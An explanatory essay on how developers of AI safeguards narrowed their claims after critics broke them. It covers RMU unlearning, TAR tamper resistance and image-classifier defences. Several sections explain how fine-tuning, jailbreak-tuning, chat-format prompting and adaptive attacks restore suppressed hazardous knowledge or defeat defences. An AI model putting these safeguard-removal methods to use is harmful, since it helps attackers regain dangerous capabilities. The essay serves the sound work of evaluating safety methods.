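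Two further results support the finding. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model scored only 25% on the knowledge it was supposed to keep, and the unlearned facts still came back. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, so the developers could not attribute the result to mistakes in how the critics had applied RMU.

The invented birthdays were the exception. When Deeb and Roger first taught these to a model by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, RMU still only hid them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. This shows that unlearning can pass the test. It also means that benchmarks built on made-up facts, which a model has to learn by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

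Passing the test would not have proved deletion, however. Deeb and Roger suspect that their training might miss facts that a model hides individually in different parts of the network. When they built a model to hide some birthdays while revealing similar ones, the training brought its score on the hidden ones from 35% back to 83%, but they are unsure how far this applies to more natural cases. The test also works only for separate facts. It can't easily show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because practising part of a skill improves the rest.

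*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post summarising the research, acknowledges that removing information from the weights is a stronger requirement than the usual notion of unlearning. It would be a weak defence of RMU to say that nobody had promised to meet that requirement. Li and colleagues wrote that an unlearned model lacks the hazardous knowledge even when an attacker jailbreaks it, and they used words such as "expunge", so the critics were testing what those words ordinarily mean.

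### Which limits came first

At least three narrower claims about RMU are consistent with some or all of this evidence. The most modest is that RMU suppresses knowledge without deleting it. Li and colleagues' sentence about obfuscation was in the paper by May 2024, before either group of critics published, so it counts as a prior caveat. But it begins with "perhaps", and it appears shortly after the statement that RMU does more than hide information. The probe results behind that statement were poor evidence because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a probe can find nothing in the activations while the information is still in the weights.

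A much clearer prior caveat is that RMU protects only models served through an interface, where users can send text but can't access the weights. The newsletter included this caveat at launch, and it was part of the paper's threat model. The fine-tuning results don't refute it, and the redesigned jailbreak doesn't quite refute it either. The jailbreak changed only the text that the model read, but Łucki and colleagues needed access to the model's internals to find that text.

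The interface claim has a different problem. Later in 2024, Nathaniel Li, the WMDP paper's first author, and several of his co-authors helped write a study of jailbreaks by people in extended conversations. According to Deeb and Roger, it showed that hand-crafted attacks could jailbreak RMU, although RMU had resisted many automated ones. An ordinary user of an interface can hold a conversation, so this attack falls within the threat model that Li and colleagues chose. The evidence supports a claim closer to "RMU resists many automated jailbreaks". Like Redwood, the team deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own method.

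A further fallback is that unlearning makes attacks harder. Li and colleagues had only partly stated this caveat beforehand. They wrote that unlearning stops people repurposing open models "out of the box", which implies that it can be undone with some work, but they didn't estimate how much. Later evidence suggests that it takes very little work for anyone who can fine-tune a model. Unlearning might still deter someone who can only download a model and type questions into it. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, but they warn that researchers tend to overestimate how hard they have made it. They recommend that anyone proposing a method state whether it is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access. Much of the dispute arose because Li and colleagues didn't state this in their abstract.

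In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (December 2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain to lawyers and policymakers the distinction between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. They argue that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what generative AI produces. Even removing information may achieve less than people expect, because a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from related facts it retains.

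### Trying to delete the knowledge

Some later researchers have tried to make the broad claim true. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with a method such as RMU, which only suppresses knowledge, and adds a distillation stage. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Here the teacher is the suppressed model. The student starts from random weights rather than the teacher's, so knowledge that doesn't appear in the teacher's outputs has no obvious way to reach it. Knowledge that still appears there could be passed on, so the first stage has to suppress it thoroughly.

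The experiments used models trained on Korean and English, and others trained on arithmetic and English. They compared how quickly the suppressed model, the student and a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data learned the unwanted knowledge. The model trained from scratch never had that knowledge, so it is the baseline that tests of relearning speed usually lack. If the student relearns no faster than that model, there is good reason to call the knowledge deleted. The paper's title states its conclusion, that distillation makes unlearning robust.

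The disadvantage is that this takes far more training than RMU, which is attractive partly because it adjusts only three layers of a finished model. In these experiments, the student needed as many training steps as the original model had taken. A developer willing to do that much training could instead filter the dangerous text out of the training data from the start, though someone would have to identify all of it first. Other researchers have tried to keep the finished model and train its safeguards to survive fine-tuning.

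Much of the field still measures success as Li and colleagues did. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both measure unlearning on the WMDP benchmark by accuracy on its questions, starting from the same Zephyr-7B model. RMU had already brought that score close to chance in 2024 while leaving the knowledge recoverable, so a low score can't by itself justify the word "deletion" in a title. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests thirteen unlearning methods on AI agents, similarly objects that research on methods that change a model's weights treats the model's answers to a set of test questions as enough to show what it still knows.

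## Tamper-resistant safeguards: from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds

RMU's developers had conceded that fine-tuning could restore the knowledge their method suppressed, which left models with public weights unprotected. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, including several of those developers, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a way to train a safeguard to survive fine-tuning. In the abstracts of their second and third preprint versions, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the model's weights. In the final version, from February 2025, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds".

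An earlier version of the paper makes the broad claim, and a later version makes the narrower one. Between those versions, other researchers found that the safeguard often broke when they repeated the team's own tests a few times, but nothing on record shows that this is why the claimed number of fine-tuning steps changed.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard. The team suppressed dangerous knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with a relative of RMU that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random noise. Fine-tuning easily undoes this. After the team's test attacks, a model with only this safeguard averaged 59.4% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the original model and 25% for guessing.

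The second stage is adversarial training, as in Redwood's injury project, except that the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. One loop runs inside another. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might. In the outer loop, it measures how much dangerous ability the copy has regained and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less. The team ran the outer loop 750 times. The adjustments make this quantity as small as possible:

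λ_TR × (average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain is low if the unattacked model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have changed little. The two λs set how much each term counts.

It may not be feasible to compute exactly how a change in the weights θ would alter the result of 64 further steps. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, finds the change that would make the shifted weights safer, and applies it to the original weights.

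The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier method had trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss. When the team tried this, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered. The team instead trained the model to have high entropy after an attack, meaning that it is as uncertain as possible about the next token. Entropy is highest, at ln(128,256) ≈ 11.8, when the model gives all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. With entropy as the basis for L_TR, the simulated attacks eventually failed throughout their 64 steps.

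Making the model more resistant also reduced its knowledge of other subjects. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowered the average biology score after attacks from 40.8% to 31.3%, but it also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 62.5% to 54.9%. The original model scored 67.3% on those subjects.

The threat model gives the attacker full access to the weights but limited computing power, "such as fine-tuning for 500 steps" in the final version. It assumes the attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, since someone with that much could train a model without safeguards. It covers only fine-tuning, not jailbreaks.

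### What else changed

The number of steps in the abstract was not the only revision.

| | 2024 preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived, according to the abstract | Thousands | Hundreds |
| Length of the test attacks | Usually 1,000 steps, sometimes 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Number of test attacks | 28 | Up to 26 |
| TAR's biology score before attacks | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| TAR's average biology score after attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |
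| RMU's average biology score after attacks | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| TAR's score on other subjects | 54.9% | 54.7% |

The attacks became shorter but apparently not weaker, since RMU also did worse against the new set. By these averages, TAR kept most of its advantage, and its scores after attacks improved slightly in chemistry and cybersecurity. In the conference version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) also average each attack's results over runs with different random seeds, which makes the figures more reliable.

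The new abstract fits the new tests, since attacks of 500 steps can't support a claim about thousands. This doesn't explain why the team shortened the attacks. The project's code page, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *tamper-resistance*, has a note from 14 October 2024 about contaminated data. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that many biology-related passages had got into the retain set, the text on which a model is supposed to keep its abilities. The training had therefore partly rewarded the model for keeping what it was supposed to lose. The TAR team removed those passages and released a second model.

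A new model needs new tests, so the contamination may be why the team reran its experiments, but it isn't an obvious reason to shorten the attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk dated nine days after the note, Mazeika (2024), one of the project's two senior advisers, said that the method "actually works" and acknowledged some loss of general ability. He did not mention the contamination or give a number of steps for TAR, though the talk lasted only a few minutes.

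The final abstract gives the new figure but not the old one. That is normal for a revised preprint, and the old versions are still public. But a reader who saw "thousands" in 2024 would have to compare the two abstracts to notice the change. Redwood, by contrast, put a correction at the top of its original post.

### Repeating the tests

Qi's team, at Princeton and Google, tested TAR and RepNoise, a similar safeguard that Domenic Rosati and colleagues had published earlier that year. RepNoise turns a model's activations on harmful questions and answers into noise so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Rosati's team had reported that the model still refused over 90% of such requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Both safeguards' threat models covered only fine-tuning, and Qi's team used only attacks that fell within them.

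The simplest change Qi's team made was to shuffle the training examples and run each attack five times. RepNoise's code had always presented the examples in the same order, so each attack had one fixed result. In two of the settings Rosati's team had tested, the most successful of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one without RepNoise.

TAR had the same weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of their attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score to about 45%. When Qi's team ran each of the three attacks five times with the original code, the best run of each attack scored over 60%. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so the TAR team had not misreported anything. Their figures reflected typical runs, but an attacker can repeat an attack until it works. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance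 of working at least once in five attempts.

Attacks also became more reliable when Qi's team used a standard training program instead of the defenders' own. One attack on TAR sometimes failed until a small change in the fine-tuning settings made it work consistently.

Another finding involved no fine-tuning. The first TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format. When Qi's team put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people and another language model read the written answers, the score rose above 45%. Most people would use the model through chat, so this was hardly a jailbreak. The second TAR model, trained without the contaminated data, did not have this problem.

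Qi's team suspects that TAR works partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues had objected to the earlier loss for a similar reason, that it disrupted an attack only at the beginning. This instability would also explain why the results varied so much from run to run. If the knowledge were gone, a smoother start should not bring it back. As with RMU, the safeguards had mostly hidden what they were supposed to remove. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to weapons largely restored TAR's biology score, and 100 harmless examples largely restored a RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

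### Side effects and averages

The TAR team had measured general ability mainly with MMLU. Qi's team used a wider range of tests and found much more damage.

| | No safeguard | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

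The TAR models often wrote nonsense in reply to ordinary questions. The original tests probably missed this because MMLU is multiple-choice. The second model was better at withholding dangerous biology but worse at answering harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Both TAR models answered more harmful requests on other topics than the original model did, perhaps because the new training had weakened its tendency to refuse.

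Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim about steps, but they still write in the final abstract that TAR improves tamper resistance "while preserving benign capabilities". Their table shows a loss of 12.6 points on subjects unrelated to dangerous biology, though they acknowledge a trade-off in the text.

Qi's team also objected to averaging over attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the preprint's biology tests, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same collection of text with different settings. Only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular variant that uses less compute and trains a small number of added weights, and TAR failed against both. If 26 attacks left the biology score at 28% and the other two restored it to 70%, the average would be 31%, about what the preprint reported, but an attacker would care about the two that worked. The final version still reports averages in its main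 table, and 20 of its 26 biology attacks still use the same text.

Before publishing their critique, Qi and colleagues consulted the developers of both safeguards to check that they had reproduced the methods properly, and thanked Rosati, Tamirisa, Bharathi and Mazeika for their comments. At the TAR developers' request, they reported results for the second model by default. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published both the TAR paper and the critique in 2025.

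### Attacks outside the threat model

Qi's team advises developers to "cabin claims", or limit them to a well-defined threat model that they have tested thoroughly. It compares this with how safes are rated. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a burglar who opens it in an hour has not shown that the rating was wrong.

By the same reasoning, a jailbreak doesn't refute the claim that TAR survives fine-tuning. But Tamirisa and colleagues present their work in the abstract as a response to the need for ways of "enabling the safe release of open-weight LLMs", and someone who downloads a model can attack it however they like. A successful jailbreak would therefore show that surviving fine-tuning is not enough for safe release. Of the five parts of a claim, it would refute the purpose but not the effect.

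This matters less than it might for TAR, because the main evidence against it, some of it in the preprint, came from attacks that the threat model included. One success within the attacker's budget is enough to refute "adversaries cannot remove the safeguards", and Tamirisa and colleagues reported two. Both used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and the team acknowledged that TAR was not robust to it but expected future work to fix this easily. They had some reason for optimism. Another kind of attack had restored an earlier version's biology score to 63.9%, but after they added that attack to the training, the score fell to 24.7%, and the average across all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. A critic could take the same result as a sign that TAR protects best against attacks its developers have thought of.

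It is less clear whether Qi's results refute "hundreds" as well as "thousands", since the attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps. The final threat model gives 500 steps only as an example of a reasonable limit. Its other standard is the cost of training the model in the first place, and the difference between 500 and 1,000 steps is trivial compared with that. If each step uses 64 examples of 2,000 tokens, 1,000 steps use 128 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, more than 100,000 times as many. Anyone who can afford 500 steps can almost certainly afford 1,000, so although the narrower claim is easier to defend, it would reassure a developer only slightly more than no claim at all.

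Tamirisa and colleagues also made a more modest claim, writing in the final abstract that their results show that "progress on tamper-resistance is possible". The preprint had similarly called tamper resistance "a tractable problem on which progress can be made". Qi's results do not refute this claim, which needs only one example of progress, and TAR is one if partial success counts. Qi's team found that TAR still made some fine-tuning attacks less likely to succeed, and it accepts that such safeguards may raise an attacker's costs in some cases.

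Tamirisa and colleagues gave an even clearer caveat in the preprint's limitations section, three months before Qi's critique. They wrote that tamper resistance raises the initial effort an attack requires but "can eventually be circumvented", and that developers should treat it as a supplement to other measures. The team deserves credit for making the narrow claim before the critique. But the caveat was in an appendix, and they wrote in the abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of steps.

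### Later tests and filtered training data

By 2025, outside researchers could consistently undo the known safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. That is at or below the number of steps claimed in TAR's final abstract, so even the narrower claim now looks doubtful as a general limit on what attackers can do.

In February 2026, researchers ran a more thorough test, comparing 21 open-weight models, some with added safeguards, under nine kinds of tampering. They searched for effective attack settings separately for each pairing of model and attack, so a safeguard could not do well just because its developers had chosen ineffective ones. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning, which TAR's threat model covered, with jailbreak prompts, which it left out. Triplet, a newer safeguard, was among the strongest of those added after the main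 training.

A measure proposed in 2026 takes side effects into account by multiplying safety by capability at regular points during an attack:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

The overall result is the area under the curve of these scores. A safeguard gets no credit for making a model safe by ruining it, but the result still depends heavily on which capability test is used. The second TAR model kept 84% of the original model's score on MMLU but only 6% on school mathematics. The measure's developers demonstrated it with multiple-choice tests, which could easily have missed the loss in mathematics, TAR's worst side effect.

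In 2025, other researchers filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for new language models, hoping to make the models harder to tamper with. TAR leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights and relies on attackers failing to find it, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge, which should take more data and training. The main limitation, which the researchers stated alongside the result, is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. Filtering also can't help with models that companies have already released, because nobody can recall the copies.

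## Defences against adversarial examples and the narrowing of their threat models

Qi's team advised developers to limit their claims to a threat model they have tested thoroughly. Researchers who study image classifiers had reached the same conclusion years earlier, after published defences repeatedly failed. Their field has the longest record of how defenders describe the attacker after an attack succeeds.

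An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a neural network get it wrong. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) show two photographs that both look like a car, but a network classifies one as a cat. Such errors matter most where somebody profits from them, for example by getting malware past a filter.

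### The usual threat model for images

Any classifier fails if an attacker can replace the whole picture, so researchers limit how far the altered image x′ may be from the original x:

D(x, x′) ≤ ε

D measures distance, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Most papers use one of three measures, known as norms. L₀ is the number of pixels changed. L₂ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any one value. If an attacker changes four pixels of a grey image by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the L₀ distance is 4, the L₂ distance is √(4 × 0.25) = 1, and the L∞ distance is 0.5.

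The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights but can often send the network images and see its outputs.

These limits are artificial, since someone trying to get spam past a filter can rewrite the whole message. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that robustness to small changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic attackers, but argue that a system that fails this test will almost certainly fail harder ones. A claim to withstand small changes is therefore already narrow, and a defender has little room to narrow it further if it is refuted.

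### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues' defence, defensive distillation, adapts the student-teacher training that researchers later used for unlearning. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. If two classes score 5 and 0, their probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at a temperature of 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at a temperature of 100. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and uses its probabilities to relabel the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these softer labels, also at the high temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using it.

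The softer labels contain extra information, for instance that a handwritten 7 looks somewhat like a 1. Papernot and colleagues hoped that a network trained on them would react more smoothly to small changes. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. They concluded that the work "lays out a new foundation for securing systems based on deep learning".

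They had tested one attack. In the discussion section, they warned that distillation might still be vulnerable to three other known kinds of attack, although they expected it to help there too. But they also wrote that their defence "does not start an arms race", because existing attacks were already close to optimal against any network and it wasn't clear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. They had run no experiment to support this claim about adaptive attackers.

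*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) examined why the attack had failed. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to produce much larger scores, and in the paper's replication their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. The large scores disrupted the attack's method of choosing which pixels to change, but did not make the images harder to misclassify. After minor modifications, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, well within the original limit of 112 pixels, or about 14%. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped. The following month, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural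 Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported new attacks for all three norms, which succeeded every time on networks with and without the defence.

### What became of the claim

Two of the defence's developers, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), tested it against a second existing attack in a short report dated 19 July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They found that distillation cut the attack's success rate on the digits from 88% to under 1.5%, and concluded only that it mitigates adversarial examples made by the two methods they had now tested. They did not cite Carlini and Wagner, whose first paper came out the same month, so the report may not have been a reply. Its claim is nevertheless much narrower than the original, and Carlini and Wagner's results don't refute it, since they also found that the earlier attacks failed. However, an attacker who can use other methods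 has no reason to choose either of these two.

In May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel explicitly conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that the defence had succeeded against attacks known at the time but "can now be evaded", citing Carlini and Wagner. They also accepted the diagnosis of gradient masking. A gradient measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed a little, and many attacks use it to decide what to alter. A defence that masks gradients removes this guidance but doesn't correct the network's mistakes.

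This was an ordinary and fairly candid correction, but Papernot and McDaniel are generous to the defence when they attribute its failure to advances in attacks. Carlini and Wagner first broke it with only a slight modification of the developers' own attack, so it was probably just as weak when it first appeared.

Papernot and McDaniel also proposed a variant that adds an extra class for suspicious inputs, and they made much smaller claims for it. They said it improved robustness near the test images with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but that the benefit shrank as the changes to the images grew. They called their evaluation, which used only handwritten digits, preliminary. They tested the variant with three existing attacks, including one of Carlini and Wagner's, and checked for gradient masking. They did not report testing it against an attack designed specifically for it, the kind of test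 the original had failed.

### The 2018 and 2020 surveys

Two surveys suggest that distillation was a typical case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the 13 defence papers that ICLR had accepted that year. Nine of them claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a term for several ways a defence can deprive an attack of useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

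| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy in the re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

The critics adjusted their own claim too. In an early version of their abstract, they counted eight defences and said they had circumvented all seven that relied on obfuscated gradients. In the slides for a talk on the paper, the count is seven of nine, with one, Defense-GAN, only partly broken. Their most realistic attack on it worked 45% of the time. The early version had already reported this figure in its text, so its abstract claimed more than the evidence supported, as in several of the papers they criticised.

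The other two defences survived. Both used adversarial training, as Redwood's injury classifier later did, and their developers had made modest claims after testing them against strong attacks. The better of the two kept about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each colour value by up to 0.031 of its full range, or about 8 of 255 steps. Athalye and colleagues could not substantially reduce that figure. The first defence in the table combined adversarial training with its recoding of pixels. Its claimed accuracy at the same limit was 80%, but it actually did worse than adversarial training alone.

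Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defence papers with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, each under the threat model its developers had stated. Most of the defences added no robustness.

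The original adaptive tests had been too weak. Developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr's team needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers. One of the thirteen defences deliberately masked gradients, although the 2018 survey had shown two years earlier why that gives false confidence.

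Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but they chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail. They fixed the list before knowing the results, and they do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. Before submitting the paper, they contacted the developers of every defence. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group never answered the original message. Developers in this field therefore usually conceded a refutation, and the narrowed claims below are a minority.

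### An attacker who doesn't know about the defence

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini reduced the accuracy of two defences from a leading computer-vision conference to 0% (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*). One was a denoiser, a network that cleans up an image before it reaches the classifier. In its introduction, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) claims much higher accuracy against both white-box and black-box attacks. But the denoiser's developers also wrote that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks", meaning that the attacker knows the classifier but does not know that a denoiser protects it.

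That statement is a prior caveat, since Athalye and Carlini quote it from the paper they were criticising. It still doesn't save the defence, because the narrow claim is true of a kind of attacker who hardly exists. Someone trying to fool a protected system will at least consider that it might be protected, and the defence was public. Even a black-box attacker normally knows what kind of defence is used and lacks only the exact weights.

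The denoiser's developers took the term "oblivious" from a 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner, who had used this extremely weak attacker to show that some defences failed even against it. Other researchers then treated the oblivious attacker as a threat model worth defending against. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues report that he and Wagner regret not having made their purpose explicit, and they ask people to stop citing the study to justify this threat model.

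Some defences fail even against attacks made with no knowledge of them. AmI was meant to detect adversarial examples on face-recognition networks, and its paper was among the top 3% of submissions to NeurIPS. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) reduced AmI's detection rate to zero with such attacks. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) reported that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and that other settings stop Carlini's attack. That may well be right, but AmI with new settings is in effect a new defence, and the fair test would be an attack designed for it.

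A defender can reasonably keep some things secret from the attacker. Cryptographers, for example, publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a secret is legitimate if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. One ICLR 2018 defence rebuilds each image from small patches of clean images. Its developers told Athalye and colleagues privately that it might be stronger if the attacker didn't know the exact patching process. A private collection of patches might meet the first condition, and researchers could test whether it meets the second. The developers' suggestion is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but it is a different claim from the white-box robustness that Athalye and colleagues' survey examined.

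Similarly, a company that keeps its network's weights private can fairly say that it doesn't face white-box attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers, which is the right way to support the narrower claim that a defence resists black-box attacks. Athalye and Carlini report that in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too, so defenders should have to show that theirs is an exception.

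### Larger changes, other datasets and slower attackers

Defenders can also object that the attacker changed the image too much. They are right if the attack exceeded a limit they stated in advance. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims to withstand L₂ changes of up to 1.5. An attack that uses a different norm is informative about the defence, they write, but "is not a break" of it. Athalye and Carlini avoided the objection by keeping to a stricter limit than the papers they criticised.

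The objection is weaker if the excess is small. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes attacks that defeat then-recent defences with only slightly more distortion. A defender could truthfully say that the defence makes attackers distort the image more, but the extra distortion doesn't hinder an attacker if people still can't see it.

Limits on datasets work the same way. The Defense-GAN paper had not claimed security on the photographs in CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits instead, and it was the only one of the seven that they could not break completely. The limit was clear before the attack, but it made the claim less useful, since real attackers are more likely to target photographs. When a defender mentions such a limit only after an attack on photographs, readers have to check whether the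 paper's title and abstract had mentioned it.

Threat models can also limit the attacker's effort. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding called a stronger attack, covering many more of the random choices, "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a feasible way to do essentially that, and accuracy fell to zero. They argue that defenders shouldn't artificially cap an attacker's computing power, for example at fewer than several thousand steps, because a network isn't more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. By this standard, TAR's example of 500 fine-tuning steps would need a better justification, though fine-tuning a language model takes far more computation per step than altering a picture.

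Some developers change the defence instead of narrowing the claim. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes four rounds of attacks on SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Carlini traced SABRE's apparent success to a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%. The developers added a component the SABRE paper had not described, and he broke that version too. They revised the code twice more, and he broke both revisions, each time with a very small change. Repairing a method is legitimate, but after the first repair the published evidence no longer concerned the method its developers were defending. Each version needed its own adaptive evaluation before anyone could repeat the original claim.

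### Stating the threat model in advance

Carlini and colleagues' guidelines were meant to prevent these disputes. The nine authors included critics such as Carlini and Athalye, but also Aleksander Mądry, whose adversarial training had survived the 2018 survey, and Nicolas Papernot, the first author of the distillation paper. They treat the threat model as part of the defence and ask critics to keep to it. They argue, in Popper's terms, that a defence without a threat model either can't be refuted or is trivially easy to refute.

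The 2018 survey's example of a suitably complete claim is 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each value by at most 0.031. A critic knows exactly what would refute this claim. The developers can't later say they meant a weaker attacker, and an attack that exceeds the limit doesn't count as a refutation.

Developers must then try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Carlini and colleagues explain why ordinary testing isn't enough, using the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly. Redwood's random samples of story completions could miss rare failures for the same reason.

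Even a thorough search for attacks can only show that nobody has found one yet. Papernot and McDaniel wrote in 2017 that formal proofs of robustness were infeasible for deep networks. Certified defences now provide limited proofs, which guarantee that no change to the input below a stated size can alter a particular prediction.

One such method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image can only slightly alter the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the answer can't change within an L₂ distance of

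R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the probability of the most common class among the noisy copies and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so

R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

In practice the defender estimates p_A and p_B from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability.

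A distance of 0.64 is small. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white is an L₂ change of 1, which this certificate doesn't cover. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the certificate covers a change of 0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0017 per value, or less than half a step on the 255-step scale. More noise increases R if p_A and p_B stay the same, but it makes the copies harder to classify, which brings p_A and p_B closer together. The certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer can be certified.

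Unless the proof or the code contains an error, no attack inside the radius can refute the certificate. Critics can only object that the radius is too small or that L₂ is the wrong measure, and these objections concern the certificate's purpose. Athalye and colleagues therefore left certified defences out of their count.

### Language models

Threat models for language models are harder to specify precisely, because text has no obvious equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. The number of words changed is a poor substitute, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve a harmful request. Someone attacking a chatbot also doesn't need to keep the change small. Defenders therefore have to describe the attacker in words, which leaves more room to reinterpret the description later.

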